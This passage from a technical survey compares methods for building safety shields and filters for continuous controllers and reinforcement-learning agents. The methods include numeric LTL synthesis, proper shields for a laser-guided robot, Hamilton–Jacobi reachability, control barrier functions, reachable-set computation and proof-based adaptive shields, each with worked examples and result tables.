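| $x \le 8$ | $y \le x$, or $x < y \le 9$, or $y \ge 10$ |

The method turns this table into an ordinary LTL formula in which the environment picks a row and the system picks a range from it. The new formula has a winning strategy exactly when the original one does. A grid, by contrast, can miss an existing winning strategy because its cell boundaries are not based on the rule.

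A standard synthesis tool then solves the Boolean game. During operation, the shield determines the row for the current input, checks whether the controller's output lies in a permitted range, and calls a solver to find a replacement if it doesn't. Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the controller outputs 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four outputs are permitted. At the fifth step, the output $y$ must exceed 9 because the previous input was below 10, and it must not exceed the current input of 10. The shield therefore changes 11 to 10, the only integer that meets both conditions.

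Rodríguez and colleagues offer two designs. One uses the whole winning region and accepts outputs in any permitted range. The other uses a single Boolean strategy that picks one range at each step, and it overrides any output outside that range. This second design is faster to compute but overrides many harmless outputs.

Engineers can also shrink the table by dropping inputs that give the system more freedom than others do. The row for $x \le 8$ allows every range that $x = 9$ allows and one more, so the environment never gains by choosing it, and dropping it doesn't change whether a shield exists. But if $x$ is 0 and the controller proposes 2, which is in the extra range, the shield may now override the proposal unnecessarily.

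The solver can look for the replacement closest to the proposal. A closest value always exists over the integers, but it may not exist over the real numbers when a rule uses a strict inequality. For example, if a rule requires $y < 1$ and the controller proposes 1.5, no permitted value is closest, since 0.99 is closer than 0.9 and 0.999 is closer still. An engineer can avoid this by writing the rule as $y \le 0.99$.

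On the 13 rule sets of Wu and colleagues, the new shields took 0.157 ms on average to produce a corrected value. Requiring the closest corrected value raised the average to about 0.171 ms. Rodríguez and colleagues report 0.557 ms for the older method. That figure appears to add its extrapolation and solver times, so it would apply only when extrapolation fails. Extrapolation alone takes about 0.27 ms, so the new method is faster even when extrapolation succeeds.

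The approach works for any theory in which a program can decide formulas of the form "there are values such that for all other values...". Linear and nonlinear real arithmetic both qualify.

### Checking that a safe action always exists

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) applies this logic to a robot that crosses an unknown room with a laser scanner. The paper calls a shield *proper* if it can return a safe action for every observation and every state of its memory. Before the robot starts, a program checks that the shield is proper by treating the observation and the memory as the environment's moves and the action as the system's.

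At each step, the robot first turns and then moves forwards or backwards by a distance $a$. After the turn, a laser ray of length $l$ at angle $\theta$ from the robot's left-right axis ends $l|\cos\theta|$ to the side and $l|\sin\theta|$ ahead. For a robot of width $W$, the rule for moving forwards is

$$l\,|\cos\theta| \le \tfrac{W}{2} \;\to\; a + H < l\,|\sin\theta| ,$$

where $H$ accounts for the scanner's position on the robot. If an obstacle lies in the robot's path, the robot must stop short of it.

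With collision rules alone, the robot often moved back and forth in front of an obstacle. Kim and colleagues therefore forbid it to repeat an action in nearly the same position within a certain number of steps. This rule can leave the robot with no permitted action. With a memory of 100 steps and a coarse division of the actions, that happened in 336 of 500 test episodes. With a much finer division, it never happened in 500 episodes, but the check showed that it still could, so the tests had missed a gap, as they had with the voltage converter. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) is about explaining to engineers why no shield of this kind exists for a given rule.

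No algorithm can decide in all cases whether a shield exists if formulas may freely refer to earlier values, which is the natural way to describe motion (e.g. "the position equals the previous position plus the previous action"). Kim and colleagues instead describe motion by looking ahead, as in "if $x + a$ lies in region $r$, then the next position lies in $r$". This keeps the problem decidable, but the current state and action must fully determine the next values that the rule mentions. Wind that pushes the robot sideways would violate this assumption.

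The tests used 30 state variables and 2 action variables. Each entry gives the share of successful runs, then the share of collisions:

| Controller | No shield | Collision rules | Loop rule added | Closest safe turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
| Same controller without laser data | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

Picking the closest safe turn made a large difference only for the controller without laser data, which needed frequent corrections. The remaining collisions occurred because obstacles fit between the laser rays. In a second test, in which four agents had to keep their distance, the shield had complete information and prevented every collision.

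This robot has no momentum, which makes a proper shield easier to obtain. A car moving at 10 m/s, 5 m from a wall, has no safe action, so the requirement would fail even if a shielded car could never reach that state. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their check can be too cautious because it includes unreachable states.

### Solving the game in continuous time

Control engineers call a component that corrects unsafe commands a safety filter. One of their main tools is the continuous counterpart of the safety game. In this game, the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x,u,w)$, where the system picks $u$ and the environment picks the disturbance $w$. Let $\ell(x)$ be a function, such as the distance to a wall, with $\ell(x) \ge 0$ exactly when $x$ is safe.

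Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes $V(x,t)$, the lowest value of $\ell$ that the system can guarantee between time $t$ and a final time $T$. At the end, $V(x,T) = \ell(x)$, and before that

$$\min\Big\{\, \ell(x) - V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w) \Big\} = 0 .$$

The states with $V \ge 0$ are the winning region. Each part of the equation corresponds to a part of the fixed-point algorithm: comparing $V$ with $\ell$ to keeping only safe states, the maximum over $u$ and minimum over $w$ to the controllable predecessor, and solving backwards from $T$ to the rounds. If $V$ stops changing as the horizon grows, the system can stay safe forever from every state with $V \ge 0$.

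The equation has an exact solution for the braking car from the previous section. The car's distance $d$ to the wall changes at the rate $-v$, its speed $v$ changes at the rate $u$, and full braking means $u = -5$. The solution is $V(d,v) = d - v^2/10$, the margin $m$ used as a coordinate there. With $\ell = d$, the first term in the equation is $v^2/10$, which is never negative. The second is $-v - uv/5$, whose largest value is 0, at $u = -5$, so the smaller of the two is 0, as required.

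Most systems have no such formula, so a program approximates $V$ on a grid. This grid grows with the number of variables as fast as the grid of a finite game, and standard solvers can handle only about six variables in practice. Numerical error can also make the computed safe set too large or too small, whereas a sound finite game can only make it too small. A filter that acts only at the boundary intervenes as abruptly as a grid-based shield.

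### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function smooths this intervention. It is a function $h$ that is at least 0 only in safe states, and from every state with $h \ge 0$ the system must have an action $u$ with

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If the shield enforces this inequality at all times, $h$ never falls below $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so it can't become negative. For many systems, the inequality is linear in $u$, and the shield finds the closest permitted action by solving a small quadratic program.

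For the car, $h = d - v^2/10$ gives the condition $u \le 5\alpha h/v - 5$. At 10 m/s and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | −4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

If the controller tries to hold the car's speed, the shield starts braking gently at 20 m, although the car could still stop from 10 m. By the minimum-interference standard used for finite games, the shield changes harmless actions between 20 m and 10 m. With $\alpha = 5$, it would not intervene until 12 m, but it would then brake more abruptly.

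The method needs no grid, so it can handle many more variables, but someone has to find $h$. The obvious choice, $h = d$, fails because its condition, $v \le \alpha d$, doesn't depend on braking, so no action can satisfy it when the car is too fast. The choice of $h$ must also account for the limits of the equipment. If the brakes could manage only 4 m/s², the condition in the last row of the table would be impossible to meet. The inequality has to hold at every moment, so a shield that acts every 0.1 seconds needs an additional margin.

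### Computing reachable sets during operation

A shield can also calculate on demand where each action could take the system. Niklas Kochdumper and colleagues did this in 2023 with polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre point plus combinations of several line segments, and computers can shift, stretch and add such shapes quickly. Polynomial zonotopes are a more flexible version, which the team used to describe the set of reachable states as a function of the action. An optimizer then finds the safe action closest to the agent's proposal.

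In one dimension, the idea reduces to intervals. Suppose wind can push the corridor drone up to 0.1 m either way in each step. At velocity $u$, the drone moves between $0.5u - 0.1$ and $0.5u + 0.1$ metres. This interval must stay between −1 and 1.5, which allows velocities from −1.8 to 2.8 m/s, so the shield now lowers the proposed 4.2 m/s to 2.8.

The calculation covers only states near the current one, so it doesn't need a grid of the full state space. But a set that covers the next two seconds doesn't show that the system is safe after that. To protect the system for longer, the shield also needs a safe way to continue, such as a braking manoeuvre that ends at a standstill.

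### Shields from proofs

As barrier functions suggest, a shield doesn't need the largest winning region. Any set $I$ of safe states works if the system can always keep play inside it, which in the notation of finite games means $I \subseteq F^g \cap \mathrm{CPre}(I)$. An engineer can therefore propose a set and have a theorem prover check it. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer used this approach early on, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to systems that learn about their surroundings during operation.

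Their example is a train at position $x$ with speed $v$ that must stop before point $e$. Every $T$ seconds at most, it either brakes at rate $B$ or accelerates at rate $A$. The claim to prove is

$$\textit{Init} \to [(\textit{Ctrl};\, \textit{Plant})^*]\, \textit{Safe},$$

which means that from any permitted start, the train is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion. The proof uses the set of states with $x + v^2/(2B) \le e$, from which the train can still stop. The shield allows acceleration only if

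$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e ,$$

so that the train can accelerate for a full period and then still brake in time. With $v = 20$ m/s, $A = 0.5$ m/s², $B = 1$ m/s² and $T = 1$ s, it needs about 230 m, compared with 200 m if it brakes at once. The motion in the proof follows a differential equation and may stop at any time up to $T$, so the guarantee includes the moments between decisions. At each step, the shield only has to evaluate this formula.

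A fixed formula must hold for the worst brakes and the steepest slope. Feng and colleagues use measurements to tighten the shield's assumptions. Suppose a command $u$ produces the acceleration $\theta u + \varphi$ with unknown $\theta$ and $\varphi$. If the initial bounds are $\theta \ge 0.7$ and $\varphi \le 0.1$, a braking command of 1 m/s² guarantees a deceleration of at least 0.6 m/s², and the train needs up to 333 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements show that $\theta \ge 0.9$ and $\varphi \le 0.05$, it needs at most 235 m.

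Measurements are noisy, so each new bound may be wrong with some probability $\varepsilon$. The shield subtracts $\varepsilon$ from a fixed safety budget and stops inferring such bounds when the budget runs out. Averaging several measurements allows a tighter bound for the same $\varepsilon$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a bound from one measurement needs a margin of 0.31, while a bound from an average of nine needs 0.10. On a track with an unknown slope, however, older measurements come from further back, where the slope may differ. A learned policy decides how many measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use. It must decide without seeing the measured values, because otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones.

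In the experiments, no shielded agent crashed. The table gives the average return after training:

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
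| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

The adaptive shield recovered most of the return lost with the fixed one. The robot could never cross the river with the fixed shield because it could not locate the bridge, but with the adaptive shield it learned to switch on its lamp near the water and search along the bank. In the aircraft task, the shield treats the other aircraft as an opponent until there is evidence that it follows the collision-avoidance protocol.

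Shielding added at most 15% to the running time during training. The main effort comes before training, when an expert has to write the model and find the set $I$. The prover can check simple cases automatically, but others require proofs by hand. The guarantee also depends on the assumed noise distribution and on a limit to how quickly the slope changes.

### Rich rules, small corrections and many variables

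The methods divide the work differently between the design stage and each step of operation:

| Method | Before operation | At each step | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Boolean game without impossible outputs | Linear program, under 0.5 ms | Rules must contain the thresholds |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Exact Boolean version of the rule | Solver, about 0.2 ms in tests | Theory must be decidable |
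| Kim and colleagues | Check that a safe action always exists | Solver with a time limit | Motion must be predictable |
| Hamilton–Jacobi | Value function on a grid | Table lookup | About six variables |
| Barrier functions | Finding $h$ | Quadratic program | No general recipe for $h$ |
| Reachable sets | Model of motion and disturbances | Reachable set and optimization | Limited horizon |
| Feng and colleagues | Proof of a safe set | Evaluating a formula | Expert work |

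The first three methods can enforce rules that depend on the past, such as a minimum time for a valve. The control-theoretic methods, in their basic form, only keep the state inside a fixed set. To enforce the valve rule with them, an engineer must add a timer to the state, which reintroduces part of the safety automaton.

Solver time depends heavily on the rule. The shields of Rodríguez and colleagues take a fraction of a millisecond. Kim and colleagues use rules that involve many more variables and the geometry of the laser rays, and they don't classify their method as real-time. If their optimizer doesn't finish by its deadline, the shield uses any safe action the solver can find, which may be far from the action the controller proposed.

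Small corrections also don't guarantee better learning. Projection did worse on average than replacement in experiments by Krasowski and colleagues. The nearest safe action often lies on the edge of the safe set, where the next proposal may need correcting too.

All these methods require equations or rules for how the system moves. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall, 2024) extends the approximate look-ahead shields used for Atari games to continuous states and actions. The paper tests the extended shields in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and its safety guarantees are probabilistic.
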